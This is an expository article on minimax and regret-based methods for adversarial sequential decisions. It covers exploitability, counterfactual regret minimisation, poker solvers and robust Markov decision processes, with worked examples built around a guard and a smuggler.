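# Policies That Are Hard to Exploit: Minimax and Regret Methods for Sequential Decisions, and What They Cost

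## Zero-sum games, policies and exploitability

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player gains the other loses. Two-player poker is an example, and a patrol looking for intruders is roughly one too. A player whose behaviour follows a pattern can lose heavily to an opponent who works it out, and researchers have developed many algorithms to limit that loss. However, a player who prepares for the cleverest possible opponent usually wins less from a careless one.

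A player's payoff is their result at the end of a game, called a loss when it is more natural to count what the player gives up. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in every situation the player can distinguish; most of the literature calls this a "strategy". A deterministic policy always picks the same action in the same situation, while a mixed policy draws the action at random. When payoffs are random, players compare expected payoffs, which are averages weighted by probability.

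### The guard and the smuggler

Suppose a guard watches one of two gates each night, A or B, and a smuggler who cannot see where the guard stands takes goods through one of them. The guard loses nothing if the smuggler picks the guarded gate, 3 if the goods go through A unguarded, and 1 if they go through B unguarded. The smuggler gains what the guard loses.

No deterministic policy works well for the guard. If he always stands at A, a smuggler who learns this uses B, and the guard loses 1 a night. If he always stands at B, the smuggler uses A, and the guard loses 3. The smuggler has the same problem, since a guard who knew his gate would stand there. So the guard loses at least 1 if the smuggler knows his choice in advance, and 0 if the guard knows the smuggler's. The rules of the game don't determine which loss to expect.

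John von Neumann closed this gap in a 1928 paper. Kjeldsen (2001) reconstructs his argument in *John von Neumann's Conception of the Minimax Theorem*. Von Neumann first supposed, against the rules of the game, that the second player knew the first player's choice. The first player should then pick the action whose worst outcome is least bad. Next, von Neumann let each player choose probabilities instead of an action, and then draw the action at random, as if from an urn of numbered balls.

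For the guard this works as follows. Let him stand at A with probability p. If the smuggler uses A, the guard's expected loss is 3(1 − p), since he loses 3 whenever he is at B. If the smuggler uses B, the expected loss is p. Raising p lowers the first figure and raises the second, so the larger of the two is smallest where they meet:

3(1 − p) = p, which gives p = 3/4.

At that point the guard loses 0.75 a night on average, whatever the smuggler does. If the smuggler uses A with probability q, the guard loses an average of 1 − q by standing at A and 3q by standing at B. These are equal at q = 1/4, where the loss is again 0.75. The guard can therefore keep the average loss from rising above 0.75, and the smuggler can keep it from falling below 0.75, so neither can do better against a competent opponent.

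Von Neumann proved that the two figures always coincide. Write g(i, j) for the first player's payoff when the players take actions i and j, and let x and y be their mixed policies. The expected payoff is

h(x, y) = Σᵢ Σⱼ g(i, j) xᵢ yⱼ,

and the minimax theorem states that, for any finite two-player zero-sum game,

max over x of (min over y of h(x, y)) = min over y of (max over x of h(x, y)).

The left side describes the game in which the first player must fix a mixture before the second replies, and the right side reverses the order. Going second can never hurt, so the left side is at most the right. Surprisingly, it does not help either. An opponent who moves second knows the guard's probabilities but not tonight's draw.

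Plotting the guard's expected loss against p shows why. Each of the smuggler's actions gives a straight line (a plane, in games with more actions). The guard's worst-case loss at each p is the height of the highest line there, so the worst case forms a bowl. At the bottom of the bowl, some lines slope down and others slope up, and some weighted average of them is flat. Those weights are the smuggler's minimax policy. Here the slopes are −3 and +1, so weights of 1/4 and 3/4 give an average slope of zero.

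### Value, best response and exploitability

The common number in the theorem is the value of the game, the expected payoff a player can guarantee when both sides play optimally. For the guard it is −0.75. A minimax policy has the highest possible worst-case expected payoff, and in a two-player zero-sum game it secures the value. A best response is the policy that earns the most against a fixed opponent policy. Two policies that are best responses to each other form a Nash equilibrium. In zero-sum games the equilibrium policies are the minimax policies, so programs that approximate them are often called "near-equilibrium". In other games, if the players choose policies from different equilibria, those policies may not form an equilibrium together. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling note in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* that in a zero-sum game they always do, and that all equilibria have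 the same value.

Exploitability measures how far a policy falls short of this standard. With v for the value and u(x, y) for the player's expected payoff, the exploitability of x is

ex(x) = v − min over y of u(x, y),

the shortfall below the value against an opponent who best-responds. A policy is ε-safe if its exploitability is at most ε. A minimax policy has exploitability zero.

| Guard's policy | Loss if smuggler uses A | Loss if smuggler uses B | Worst case | Exploitability | Loss if smuggler uses A one time in ten |
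|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| Always B | 3 | 0 | 3 | 2.25 | 0.30 |
| Fair coin | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| A with probability 3/4 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |

Choosing a gate by flipping a fair coin is worse here than always standing at A. Randomizing protects the guard only if the probabilities fit the stakes at each gate, and an even split leaves the higher-stakes gate unguarded half the time.

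The last column shows the trouble with minimax play. Kjeldsen mentions a common criticism of von Neumann's solution, that it is too defensive. Suppose a careless smuggler uses A only one time in ten. The guard's best response is to always stand at B, which loses 0.3 a night, while the minimax policy still loses 0.75. But always standing at B has an exploitability of 2.25, five times the 0.45 gain, and the guard loses that much more than the minimax value if the smuggler notices and switches to A. The same ratio holds for intermediate policies, since each tenth of probability that the guard moves from A to B reduces the loss against the careless smuggler by 0.06 and adds 0.3 to the worst case. If the guard thinks he faces either this smuggler or a perfect best-responder, leaving the minimax policy lowers his expected loss only when he is more than five-sixths sure that the smuggler is the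 careless one.

### Games with many moves

The guard and the smuggler each make one decision. The usual model for longer games is the extensive-form game, a tree whose branches are the players' actions and chance events and whose end points carry the payoffs. Positions that a player cannot tell apart belong to one information set, and a policy must use the same action probabilities at all of them. In Kuhn poker, a three-card game, a player who holds the queen does not know whether the opponent has the jack or the king, so those two positions form a single information set.

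A Markov decision process (MDP) models a single agent whose surroundings respond with given probabilities. It consists of states, the actions available in each state, the reward for each action, and the probability that the action leads to each possible next state. For example, if a guard needs an hour to walk between gates, his position is part of the state. In a zero-sum game, once the opponent's policy is fixed and known, her moves can be treated as chance events, so finding a best response to her is a single-agent problem. Finding a minimax policy is harder because the opponent's policy is not given.

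Much of the evidence on exploitability comes from poker. In two-player limit Texas hold'em, each player gets two private cards, the dealer then reveals five shared cards, and the players make bets of fixed size over four rounds. Leduc hold'em is a much smaller game that researchers devised for testing, with six cards, two betting rounds and at most two bets per round. Results in limit hold'em are in thousandths of a small bet won per hand (mb/h), where a small bet is the fixed bet size in the first two rounds.

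For scale, Johanson and colleagues note that a player who folds every hand loses 750 mb/h, and that a player who is 10 mb/h better than another needs over a million hands to be 95% certain of finishing ahead. In *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved*, Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017) count 12 information sets in Kuhn poker, 288 in Leduc and 3.19 × 10¹⁴ in limit hold'em. Even Leduc has more than 10⁸⁶ deterministic policies, so nobody can write the game out as a table like the guard's, and larger games need special algorithms.

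The guard's dilemma also arises in full-scale poker. Johanson and colleagues recorded up to five million hands from each of seven poker programs, estimated how often each program took each action, and computed a best response to those frequencies in a simplified version of the game. One of the seven, A60, was a failed attempt at an exploitive player. It lost 2,170 mb/h to the policy built against it, nearly three times what it would lose by always folding. CFR5, a near-equilibrium program, beat A60 by only 93 mb/h, so it gave up at least 2,077 mb/h in winnings. The true figure may be higher, because the simplification probably missed some of A60's weaknesses. But the policy built against A60 lost to CFR5 and to each of the other six programs, by between 305 and 701 mb/h, while CFR5 lost to none of the seven.

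Small errors in the model of an opponent also reduced winnings. Two of the programs, S1239 and S1399, came from the same method and differed only in how long it had run. The best response to S1399 beat S1239 by 75 mb/h, while the policy built for S1239 beat it by 106 mb/h.

How much a minimax policy gains from a weak opponent depends on the game. Müller, Schneider and colleagues (2025) point out in *Best of Both Worlds* that if a zero-sum game is symmetric, meaning the players could swap seats without changing anything, a minimax policy that uses every action with some probability only breaks even on average. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, playing each option a third of the time breaks even against someone who always plays rock. The guard's loss is likewise fixed at 0.75. A minimax policy can do better in poker, where many actions are plain mistakes against good play. Bowling and colleagues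 put their near-minimax program Cepheus online, and it beat visitors of every level. Its winnings ranged from 225 thousandths of a big blind per hand (mb/h) against the weakest fifth of the regular players to 87 mb/h against the strongest fifth. (The big blind in this game equals a small bet.) We don't know how much more a best response would have won from those visitors.

Match results are also a poor guide to exploitability. Hyperborean 2009, a competition program, lost 18.9 mb/h to Cepheus, less than the 22.5 its 2008 predecessor lost, but its exploitability was higher, at 440.8 compared with 266.8. A near-minimax opponent does not try to exploit weaknesses, so a program can have large ones and still do well against it.

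### Repeated play and regret

When the same game is repeated, it matters whether the opponent reacts. An oblivious opponent fixes its behaviour in advance, like a smuggler who follows a timetable, while an adaptive opponent responds to the agent's past actions, like a smuggler who logs the guard's positions. The minimax guarantee holds against both, as long as the guard draws its position independently each night.

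A guard who wants to profit from a timetable has to learn it, and the usual yardstick for learning is external regret: the learner's total loss minus that of the best fixed action or policy, with the opponent's actual moves held fixed. Over T rounds, if the learner plays xₜ, the opponent plays yₜ, and ℓ is the loss,

R = Σₜ ℓ(xₜ, yₜ) − min over x of Σₜ ℓ(x, yₜ).

Suppose the smuggler uses A on 10 nights out of 100. A guard who always stood at B would have lost 30, and one who always stood at A would have lost 90. A guard who learned along the way and lost 42 has a regret of 12. The minimax guard expects to lose 75, for a regret of 45.

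Müller and colleagues compare minimax policies with regret minimisation in symmetric games, whose value is zero. A player who uses a minimax policy in all T rounds expects to lose nothing but may win nothing. A player who runs a good regret-minimising algorithm risks a total loss of order √T, but can win an amount of order T if the opponent plays badly. Over many rounds the possible gain is much larger than the possible loss, since √T becomes a negligible fraction of T. The algorithm's appeal depends on how many rounds are actually played and whether the player can withstand the early losses.

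Regret holds the smuggler's actual moves fixed, so the loss of 30 for always-B assumes that he would still have visited A only ten times with the guard at B every night. An oblivious smuggler would have done so, but an adaptive one would have moved to A, and the loss would have climbed towards 300. Policy regret, a different measure, accounts for such reactions. Müller and colleagues promise large winnings against oblivious opponents.

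### When the opponent can watch first

Sometimes the order of play is known, as when an intruder can study a patrol for weeks before acting. The commitment value, or Stackelberg value, is the highest expected payoff a player can get by committing to a mixed policy that the other player sees and best-responds to. In a zero-sum game it equals the ordinary value, because the minimax calculation already assumes that the opponent knows the probabilities.

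When the two sides' interests are not exactly opposed, a player can gain by publicly committing to a strategy. Suppose the smuggler earns 1 at either unguarded gate, while the guard still loses 3 if he gets through at A and 1 at B. If both choose at the same moment, the only equilibrium has the guard standing at each gate half the time and the smuggler using A a quarter of the time, and the guard loses 0.75 on average. If the guard instead commits publicly to standing at A 51% of the time, the smuggler gets through slightly more often at B. He therefore always goes to B, where a crossing does the guard less harm, and the guard's average loss falls to 0.51.

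### What protection can cost

Researchers use several baselines to measure how much payoff a policy gives up for protection, and the resulting figures are not interchangeable. Forgone gain is how much less a minimax policy earns than the best response to a particular flawed opponent. It is 0.45 a night against the smuggler who uses A one time in ten, and zero against one who uses it one time in four.

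Randomising can also reduce a player's reward for reasons unrelated to the opponent's mistakes. Suppose the guard collects tolls worth 0.2 a night, but only when he stands at B. His minimax policy does not change, because the toll lowers both of his possible losses at B by the same amount. He still stands at A three nights in four, so he collects on average 0.15 a night less in tolls than a guard who always stands at B, even if no smuggler ever comes.

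Making a policy robust to errors in the model can worsen its performance when the model is right. The guard's best estimate of the damage at A is 3, but suppose it could be as high as 7. Preparing for 7 means standing at A with probability 7/8, which caps the expected loss at 0.875. If the damage is actually 3, a smuggler who knows the policy uses B, and the guard's expected loss is 0.875 instead of the 0.75 he could have guaranteed. Performance under the model the guard believed most likely is called nominal performance, and he gave up 0.125 of it for robustness.

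Regret is the extra loss that comes from not knowing in advance which fixed policy will turn out best. The learner who lost 42 over 100 nights lost 12 more than a guard who stood at B every night, but still did far better than minimax play. Against a smuggler who adapts, the same learner may lose more than 0.75 a night, because gate A is easier to get through whenever the learner favours B to test a pattern.

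## Computing minimax policies in sequential games

The guard could find his minimax policy from one equation because he had only two gates to choose from. With more actions, the calculation becomes a linear programme, a problem of making a linear expression as large as possible while satisfying linear inequalities. In the notation of the minimax theorem, the player chooses probabilities xᵢ and a number v to

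maximise v, subject to Σᵢ g(i, j) xᵢ ≥ v for every opponent action j, with Σᵢ xᵢ = 1 and every xᵢ ≥ 0.

Each inequality guarantees the player at least v against one of the opponent's actions, so the largest possible v is the value of the game. For the guard, whose payoffs are the negatives of his losses, the inequalities are −3(1 − p) ≥ v and −p ≥ v, and the largest v is −0.75, at p = 3/4. Solving the programme also gives the smuggler's minimax policy, because his problem is the dual of the guard's. Linear programming is practical even with many thousands of actions per player.

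### Games that move between states

Shapley (1953), in *Stochastic Games*, extended the theory to games that move between states. In each state, both players choose actions simultaneously, and their actions determine the payoff and the probability of each next state. With only one player, this is an MDP. In Shapley's model, also described in the lecture notes *Lecture 1*, play stops after each step with probability at least c. If no single payoff exceeds M in size, the expected total cannot exceed M/c. Later writers often use a discount factor γ, a number below 1 that shrinks future payoffs. Littman (1994), in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, notes that γ can be thought of as the probability that play continues.

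Let V(s) be the value of the game when it starts in state s. If the players take actions i and j there and play optimally afterwards, the first player expects

Q(s, i, j) = r(s, i, j) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, i, j) V(s′),

where r is the immediate payoff and P gives the probability of moving to state s′. For a fixed state these numbers form an ordinary payoff matrix, and V(s) is the value of that matrix game:

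V(s) = max over x of (min over j of Σᵢ Q(s, i, j) xᵢ).

V appears on both sides of the equation, so the usual method is iterative. It starts with a guess for the value of every state, fills in the matrices, solves each one by linear programming, and uses the results as the next guess. If the guesses are wrong by at most d, every matrix entry is wrong by at most γd, and so is the value of every matrix. The error bound therefore shrinks by a factor of γ with each iteration.

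Suppose that catching the smuggler ends the smuggling for good, and that after a successful crossing the contest continues the next night with probability 0.9. Starting from zero, the estimate of the guard's expected total loss rises to 0.75, then 1.15, 1.35 and 1.45, and settles at 1.55. A crossing at either gate therefore adds 0.9 × 1.55 = 1.40 in expected future losses, which raises the loss from a crossing from 3 to 4.40 at A and from 1 to 2.40 at B. Because the ratio between the two losses is now smaller, the guard should stand at A about 65% of the time instead of 75%.

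An MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy, but a stochastic game may not, because the players choose at the same moment, as the guard and the smuggler do. Whether a player needs to randomise depends on the matrix at each state. If gate B were locked on some nights, the guard would stand at A on those nights but must still randomise on the others. When players take turns and see everything, as in backgammon, a deterministic policy is enough. In every case the player can use a stationary policy, whose probabilities depend only on the current state.

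Shapley's result requires discounting. Mertens and Neyman proved in 1982 that the discounted values approach a limit as the discounting fades (Attia and Oliu-Barton, 2019, *A formula for the value of a stochastic game*). However, according to Littman, some games have no optimal policy without discounting, because it is often best to put off a risky action indefinitely.

### Learning the policy by playing

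The repeated calculation requires the transition probabilities. Littman's algorithm, minimax-Q, estimates Q from experience instead. It adapts Q-learning, a standard method for MDPs in which an agent keeps a running estimate of how good each action is in each state. After each step from s to s′ with payoff r, minimax-Q makes the update

Q(s, i, j) ← (1 − α) Q(s, i, j) + α (r + γ V(s′)),

where the learning rate α falls over time. The algorithm then solves the linear programme for state s to get a new V(s) and new action probabilities. Ordinary Q-learning ignores the opponent's action and takes the value of the best single action, so it is designed to find deterministic policies.

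Littman tested both algorithms on a two-player version of soccer on a four-by-five grid. Each player moves one square or stands still, and the game carries out the moves in random order. A player who tries to enter the other's square loses the ball. A defender who guesses the attacker's move can therefore block it, and a clever defender can block any deterministic attack forever.

Each algorithm trained two policies for a million steps each, one against a random opponent and one against a second copy of the same learner. Littman then froze each policy and used Q-learning to train a challenger against it. The table gives the percentage of completed games that each policy won.

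| Learning method | Training opponent | Against random play | Against a hand-written policy | Against its own challenger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-Q | Random | 99.3 | 48.1 | 35.0 |
| Minimax-Q | Itself | 99.3 | 53.7 | 37.5 |
| Q-learning | Random | 99.4 | 26.1 | 0.0 |
| Q-learning | Itself | 99.5 | 76.3 | 0.0 |

Neither Q-learning policy scored against its challenger, though one had the best record against the other two opponents. A true minimax policy would have won about half its games against any challenger, and Littman attributes the minimax-Q policies' shortfall to training that stopped too early. The challengers were also imperfect learners, so a true best response might have beaten the minimax-Q policies by more.

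Here too, the policy designed to be hard to exploit scored far fewer goals against the random opponent. In 100,000 steps, the Q-learning policy trained against that opponent finished 11,300 games and won nearly all of them. The minimax-Q policy, also trained against it, won the same share but finished only 6,500 games.

### Hidden information

Both players in Littman's game can see the whole board, but poker players cannot see each other's cards. A state-by-state calculation therefore doesn't work in poker, because the value of a position depends on what the opponent would have done with other cards. Rewriting the whole game as one matrix also fails, because even Leduc hold'em has far too many deterministic policies.

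The sequence form avoids this explosion. Suppose a player in Kuhn poker passes with probability 0.5 and then calls a bet with probability 0.4. Her expected payoff depends on the product, 0.2, and a linear programme cannot handle products of unknowns. The sequence form treats the product as the unknown and calls it a weight, with one weight for each sequence of the player's own actions. The weights for "pass, then call" and "pass, then fold" must add up to the weight for "pass", which is a linear condition. If the opponent's weights are fixed, the expected payoff is also linear, so the game becomes a linear programme whose size grows in line with the game tree. Dividing the weight for "pass, then call" by the weight for "pass" recovers the probability of calling. Bowling and colleagues report that Gilpin and Sandholm used this method in 2005 to solve Rhode Island hold'em, a test game with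 3.94 million information sets. Much larger games need too much memory, because the storage required for efficient linear programming grows with the square of the number of information sets.

### Regret matching in the guard's game

A cheaper approach is to let two learners play each other and average what they do. Regret matching is a simple rule for such a learner. After each round, the player adds to a running total for each action a how much better that action would have done than the policy actually played:

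R(a) = Σₜ [u(a, yₜ) − u(xₜ, yₜ)].

In the next round the player uses each action with probability

x(a) = R⁺(a) / Σ_b R⁺(b),

where R⁺ is R if R is positive and zero otherwise. If no total is positive, the player gives every action the same probability.

In the guard's game, both players start at 50–50. The guard expects to lose 1 in the first round. He would have lost 0.5 by standing at A and 1.5 by standing at B, so his totals are +0.5 for A and −0.5 for B, and he stands at A in round two. The table shows how both players continue from there, using expected payoffs instead of random draws.

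| Round | Probability guard is at A | Probability smuggler uses A | Guard's totals afterwards (A, B) | Smuggler's totals afterwards (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5, −0.5 | 0.5, −0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5, −3.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5, −4.5 | 0, 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0.5, −3.5 | −1, 1 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | −5, 1 |
| 9 | 0.5 | 0 | 0, 1 | −4, 1 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | −1, 1 | −1, 1 |
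| 11 | 0 | 0 | −2, 1 | 2, 1 |

From round four to round eight, the smuggler uses B every night while the guard's total for B climbs back above zero. The guard then switches to B, and soon the smuggler has reason to return to A. The policies keep changing, and the guard's policy in round eleven, always B, is the worst one he could use. But over the eleven rounds, the guard has stood at A with an average probability of 8/11, or 0.73, and the smuggler has used A with an average probability of 2/11, or 0.18. The minimax probabilities are 0.75 for the guard and 0.25 for the smuggler.

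### Why low regret gives a near-minimax policy

Write x̄ and ȳ for the two average policies, ū for the first player's average payoff, and ε₁ and ε₂ for the players' average regrets. By the definition of regret, the first player's best fixed policy would have earned ū + ε₁ per round. Expected payoffs are linear in the opponent's probabilities, so playing a fixed policy against each of the opponent's policies in turn earns the same on average as playing it against ȳ every time. The same reasoning applies to the second player, whose winnings are the first player's losses. Therefore

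max over x of u(x, ȳ) = ū + ε₁ and min over y of u(x̄, y) = ū − ε₂.

The value of the game lies between these two numbers, because x̄ cannot guarantee more than the value and ȳ cannot hold the first player below it. The exploitability of each policy is the distance between its number and the value, so the two exploitabilities add up to ε₁ + ε₂. If both average regrets are below ε, each average policy is 2ε-safe.

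In the eleven rounds, for example, the guard's average regret is 1/11 and the smuggler's is 2/11, which add up to 0.273. The guard's average policy can lose up to 0.818 a night, an exploitability of 0.068, while the smuggler's guarantees him only 0.545, an exploitability of 0.205. The two exploitabilities also add up to 0.273.

Regret matching keeps a player's average regret below Δ√n/√T, where Δ is the largest possible payoff difference between two actions in a round, n is the number of actions and T is the number of rounds. Halving the bound therefore takes four times as many rounds. For the guard, with Δ = 3 and n = 2, a bound of 0.01 takes 180,000 rounds, although the actual regret is often much lower.

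### Counterfactual regret minimisation

*Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, 2007) introduced counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), which runs regret matching separately at every information set. CFR repeats four steps.

1. For each information set and each action, compute the counterfactual value. This is the payoff from taking the action there and then following the current policies, weighted by the probability that chance and the opponent would bring play to each position in the set. The player's own probability of getting there is left out.
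2. Subtract the average of these values under the player's current policy. The difference is the action's counterfactual regret for this round, and the algorithm adds it to a running total.
3. Set the next policy at each information set by regret matching on the totals.
4. Update the average policy. At each information set, each round counts in proportion to the probability that the player's own actions would have led there.

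For example, in Kuhn poker each player puts in one chip and may bet one more. Suppose a player holding the queen has passed, and the opponent has bet. The opponent has the king or the jack, each in one deal out of six, and currently bets every king and half the jacks, so the weights are 1/6 for the king and 1/12 for the jack. Calling loses two chips to the king and wins two from the jack, for a counterfactual value of −1/6. Folding loses one chip either way, for −1/4. If the player currently calls half the time, the average is −5/24, so the regret for calling rises by 1/24 and the regret for folding falls by 1/24. Because the weights leave out her own probability of passing, she still learns how to respond to a bet in rounds where her current policy rarely passes.

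Zinkevich and colleagues proved that a player's average regret over the whole game is at most the sum of the positive average regrets at that player's information sets. This holds because one can turn the current policy into a better one by changing it at one information set at a time, starting from the last decisions and working backwards, and each change gains no more than the regret at that set. The proof requires that players never forget what they knew or did. CFR stores only a few numbers per information set, so its memory use grows in proportion to the number of information sets.

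### Simplified games and the solution of limit hold'em

Zinkevich and colleagues could not fit limit hold'em into memory, so they simplified it. They sorted the possible card sequences in each round into ten groups by hand strength, and a policy had to treat all the sequences in a group alike. This reduced the number of game states from 9.17 × 10¹⁷ to 1.65 × 10¹². After two billion iterations, which took less than 14 days on four processors, the policy's exploitability was 2.2 mb/h.

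That figure only covers opponents who play the simplified game. A real opponent can tell apart hands that the policy treats as the same. Hyperborean 2007, a competition program built with a variant of CFR, had an exploitability of 298 mb/h in the full game. Solving the simplified game more exactly doesn't remove this problem. Bowling and colleagues compare Hyperborean 2011 with CFR-BR, a program that used the same simplified game but searched for the policy with the lowest exploitability in the full game. CFR-BR's exploitability was 37 mb/h, against 106 for Hyperborean, although the two lost about equally to the near-minimax program Cepheus.

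Bowling and colleagues solved the whole game to produce Cepheus, first published in 2015. They used CFR+, a variant of CFR that resets negative regret totals to zero after every update. If both players in the guard's game used this rule, the guard would try B again in round five instead of round nine. Bowling and colleagues also compressed the stored numbers from an estimated 262 terabytes to under 11. Two hundred computers with 24 cores each ran 1,579 iterations in 68.5 days, equivalent to 900 years of work for one core.

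The final policy has an exploitability of 0.986 mb/h. Someone who played a best response to it for 12 hours a day over 70 years, at 200 hands an hour, would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of not being ahead. On that basis the researchers call the game "essentially weakly solved". They also found that, under optimal play, the dealer wins between 87.7 and 89.7 mb/h on average. Cepheus uses the policy from the last iteration instead of the average over iterations, because the average was more exploitable. The theorem about averages doesn't cover the last policy, but the researchers computed its exploitability directly, so the 0.986 figure doesn't depend on the theorem.

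### Larger games in 2025 and 2026

CFR is still getting faster. *GPU-CFR* (2026) claims an 80-fold speed-up from a new way of running it on graphics processors. But many games have far too many information sets to store a number for each. An opponent in Texas hold'em can hold any of 1,326 hands, while in Stratego, a board game in which players hide which piece is which, the pieces can be arranged in more than 10³³ ways.

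*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, a Stratego program built from neural networks that learned by playing against themselves. Such networks tend to have the same swings as the guard and the smuggler. CFR removes the swings by averaging, which takes a lot of work with large networks, so the researchers damped them instead. During training, they penalised policies for differing from random play, and gradually reduced both the penalty and the size of each update. When they reduced the penalty too quickly, the policy lost its randomness and often became easy to exploit. Training cost a few thousand dollars.

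Ataraxos beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. Niemeijer had three weeks to look for weaknesses and knew that the program would not adapt to him, so the result is more informative than that of an ordinary match. But one person's efforts over twenty games fall far short of a best response, so the result does not give an upper bound on the program's exploitability.

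Other recent programs have beaten the best humans without solving their games. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) presents Obscuro, which plays Fog of War chess, a variant in which players see only part of the board. Obscuro searches for a policy during play and runs on consumer hardware. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a program for a real-time strategy game in seven days on four graphics processors. It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

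### More players and other payoffs

The link from low regret to equilibrium depends on one player's winnings being the other's losses. Suppose two merchants make money only if they set up at the same gate. When they meet, the first earns 2 at A and 1 at B, and the second earns 1 at A and 2 at B. If they meet at A and B on alternate days, each earns 1.5 on average. Neither has any regret, since going to the same gate every day would have earned either of them at most 1. Each merchant's average policy is to choose each gate with probability one half. If they followed these policies independently, each would earn only 0.75. The first merchant could then earn 1 by always going to A, so the average policies are not an equilibrium.

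Equilibria still exist in such games. *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games* credits Fink with extending Shapley's existence result to any number of players and any payoffs. However, an equilibrium offers less protection with three or more players. No player can gain by changing policy alone, but two players who change together may push a third below its equilibrium payoff.

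CFR often works well in these games anyway. Gibson (2013), in *Regret Minimization in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, notes that CFR has produced winning programs for three-player Texas hold'em in the annual computer poker competition, although its theoretical guarantees are less well understood. Sokota and colleagues likewise beat the best existing programs at dou dizhu, a Chinese card game in which two players team up against a third.

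## Planning when an adversary chooses the dynamics

The methods described so far mostly assume that the planner knows the dynamics. In practice, people usually estimate an MDP's transition probabilities from past records, and the estimates contain errors. Iyengar (2002) warned in *Robust dynamic programming* that optimal policies are quite sensitive to such errors, so a policy that is optimal for the estimated model may do much worse in use.

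A robust MDP replaces the single estimate with an uncertainty set 𝒫, which contains every model the planner considers plausible. If R(π, P) is the expected total reward of policy π under model P, the planner looks for

max over π of (min over P in 𝒫 of R(π, P)).

Researchers usually describe the minimum as the move of an adversary, sometimes called Nature, who sees the policy and then picks the worst model from a set. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) build this set from an observed history so that it contains the true model with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The planner can then be 95% confident that the policy will earn at least its worst-case figure.

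### A safe action and a risky one

Suppose a safe action always gives a reward of 5, and a risky one gives 10 with probability p and nothing otherwise. The planner's best estimate of p, used in the nominal model, is 0.7, but p could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.9. The risky action has an expected reward of 7 under the nominal model and 4 in the worst case. A planner who takes it with probability x has a worst-case expected reward of 5 − x, which is highest at x = 0. The maximin policy, the one with the best worst case, therefore always takes the safe action and gives up 2 in nominal expected reward.

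Minimax regret is a less cautious criterion. Regret is how much less the planner gets than it would have if it had known p. If p is 0.9, the best action yields 9, and the regret is 4(1 − x). If p is 0.4, the best action yields 5, and the regret is x. The larger of the two regrets is smallest when they are equal, at x = 0.8.

| Policy | Nominal value | Worst-case value | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|
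| Always safe | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Always risky | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| Risky with probability 0.8 | 6.6 | 4.2 | 0.8 |

Maximin depends only on the lower limit of the uncertainty set, and switches to the risky action as soon as that limit rises above 0.5. Minimax regret depends on both limits. If the upper limit were 0.6 instead of 0.9, it would take the risky action only half the time. *Regret Based Robust Solutions for Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (2015) notes that most robust planning research uses maximin.

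### The robust Bellman equation

In a problem with many steps, the adversary chooses a distribution over next states for each state and action. Let 𝒫(s, a) be the set of distributions available to the adversary when the agent takes action a in state s. The best worst-case value V then satisfies

V(s) = max over a of (min over p in 𝒫(s, a) of Σₛ′ p(s′) [r(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′)]).

This is the robust Bellman equation. It resembles Shapley's equation for stochastic games, except that the second player's moves are probability distributions. The same iterative method solves it, and the error again shrinks by a factor of γ with each iteration.

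The inner minimum is often easy to find. Suppose three possible next states are worth 10, 6 and 0, with estimated probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and each probability could be wrong by up to 0.1. The adversary moves 0.1 of probability from the best state to the worst, which cuts the expected value from 6.8 to 5.8. Iyengar found that robust planning takes only modestly more computation than ordinary planning when the uncertainty sets are built from statistical confidence regions.

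Iyengar (2005) also proved that the agent needs no randomisation here. The adversary has a separate reply to each action, so the worst-case value of a mixture is the average of its actions' worst-case values, which can't exceed the largest of them. Nilim and El Ghaoui, who also published in 2005, had arrived at a similar equation while studying aircraft routing. According to Iyengar, their earlier technical report did not prove that the equation's solution was the true worst-case value.

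### Rectangularity

The equation is valid only if the adversary's choice for one state and action never restricts its choices for others. This condition, called (s,a)-rectangularity, makes planning tractable, but it can also let the adversary combine choices that could never occur together.

For example, suppose there are two states, and a risky action gives a reward of 10 with probability p in the first and 1 − p in the second. The range for p is still 0.4 to 0.9, and the safe action now gives 4.5 in both states. If the agent visits each state once, taking the risky action both times gives 10p + 10(1 − p) = 10 on average, whatever p is. But a rectangular model allows p to be 0.4 in the first state and 0.9 in the second, so the risky actions appear to have expected rewards of only 4 and 1. The planner therefore chooses the safe action twice and gets 9.

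Without rectangularity, the best action in a state can depend on the starting distribution. If the agent is sure to start in the first state and visits no other, it should play safe there, because p might be 0.4. If it is equally likely to start in either state, it should take the risk in both. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) gives a similar example, in which no single policy is optimal for every starting distribution.

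Computation also becomes much harder. For general uncertainty sets, even finding the worst case of one fixed policy is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently for all large problems. Grand-Clément adapts a proof by Goh and colleagues that uses a map of towns and one-way roads. The agent has no decisions to make and collects a reward whenever it reaches the starting town. The adversary chooses the probability of taking each road, and the probabilities must add up to one over the roads out of each town and also over the roads into it. The adversary delays the reward longest by sending the agent through every other town before it returns, if the roads allow it. Finding the worst case therefore reveals whether such a tour exists, which is already known to be NP-hard to determine.

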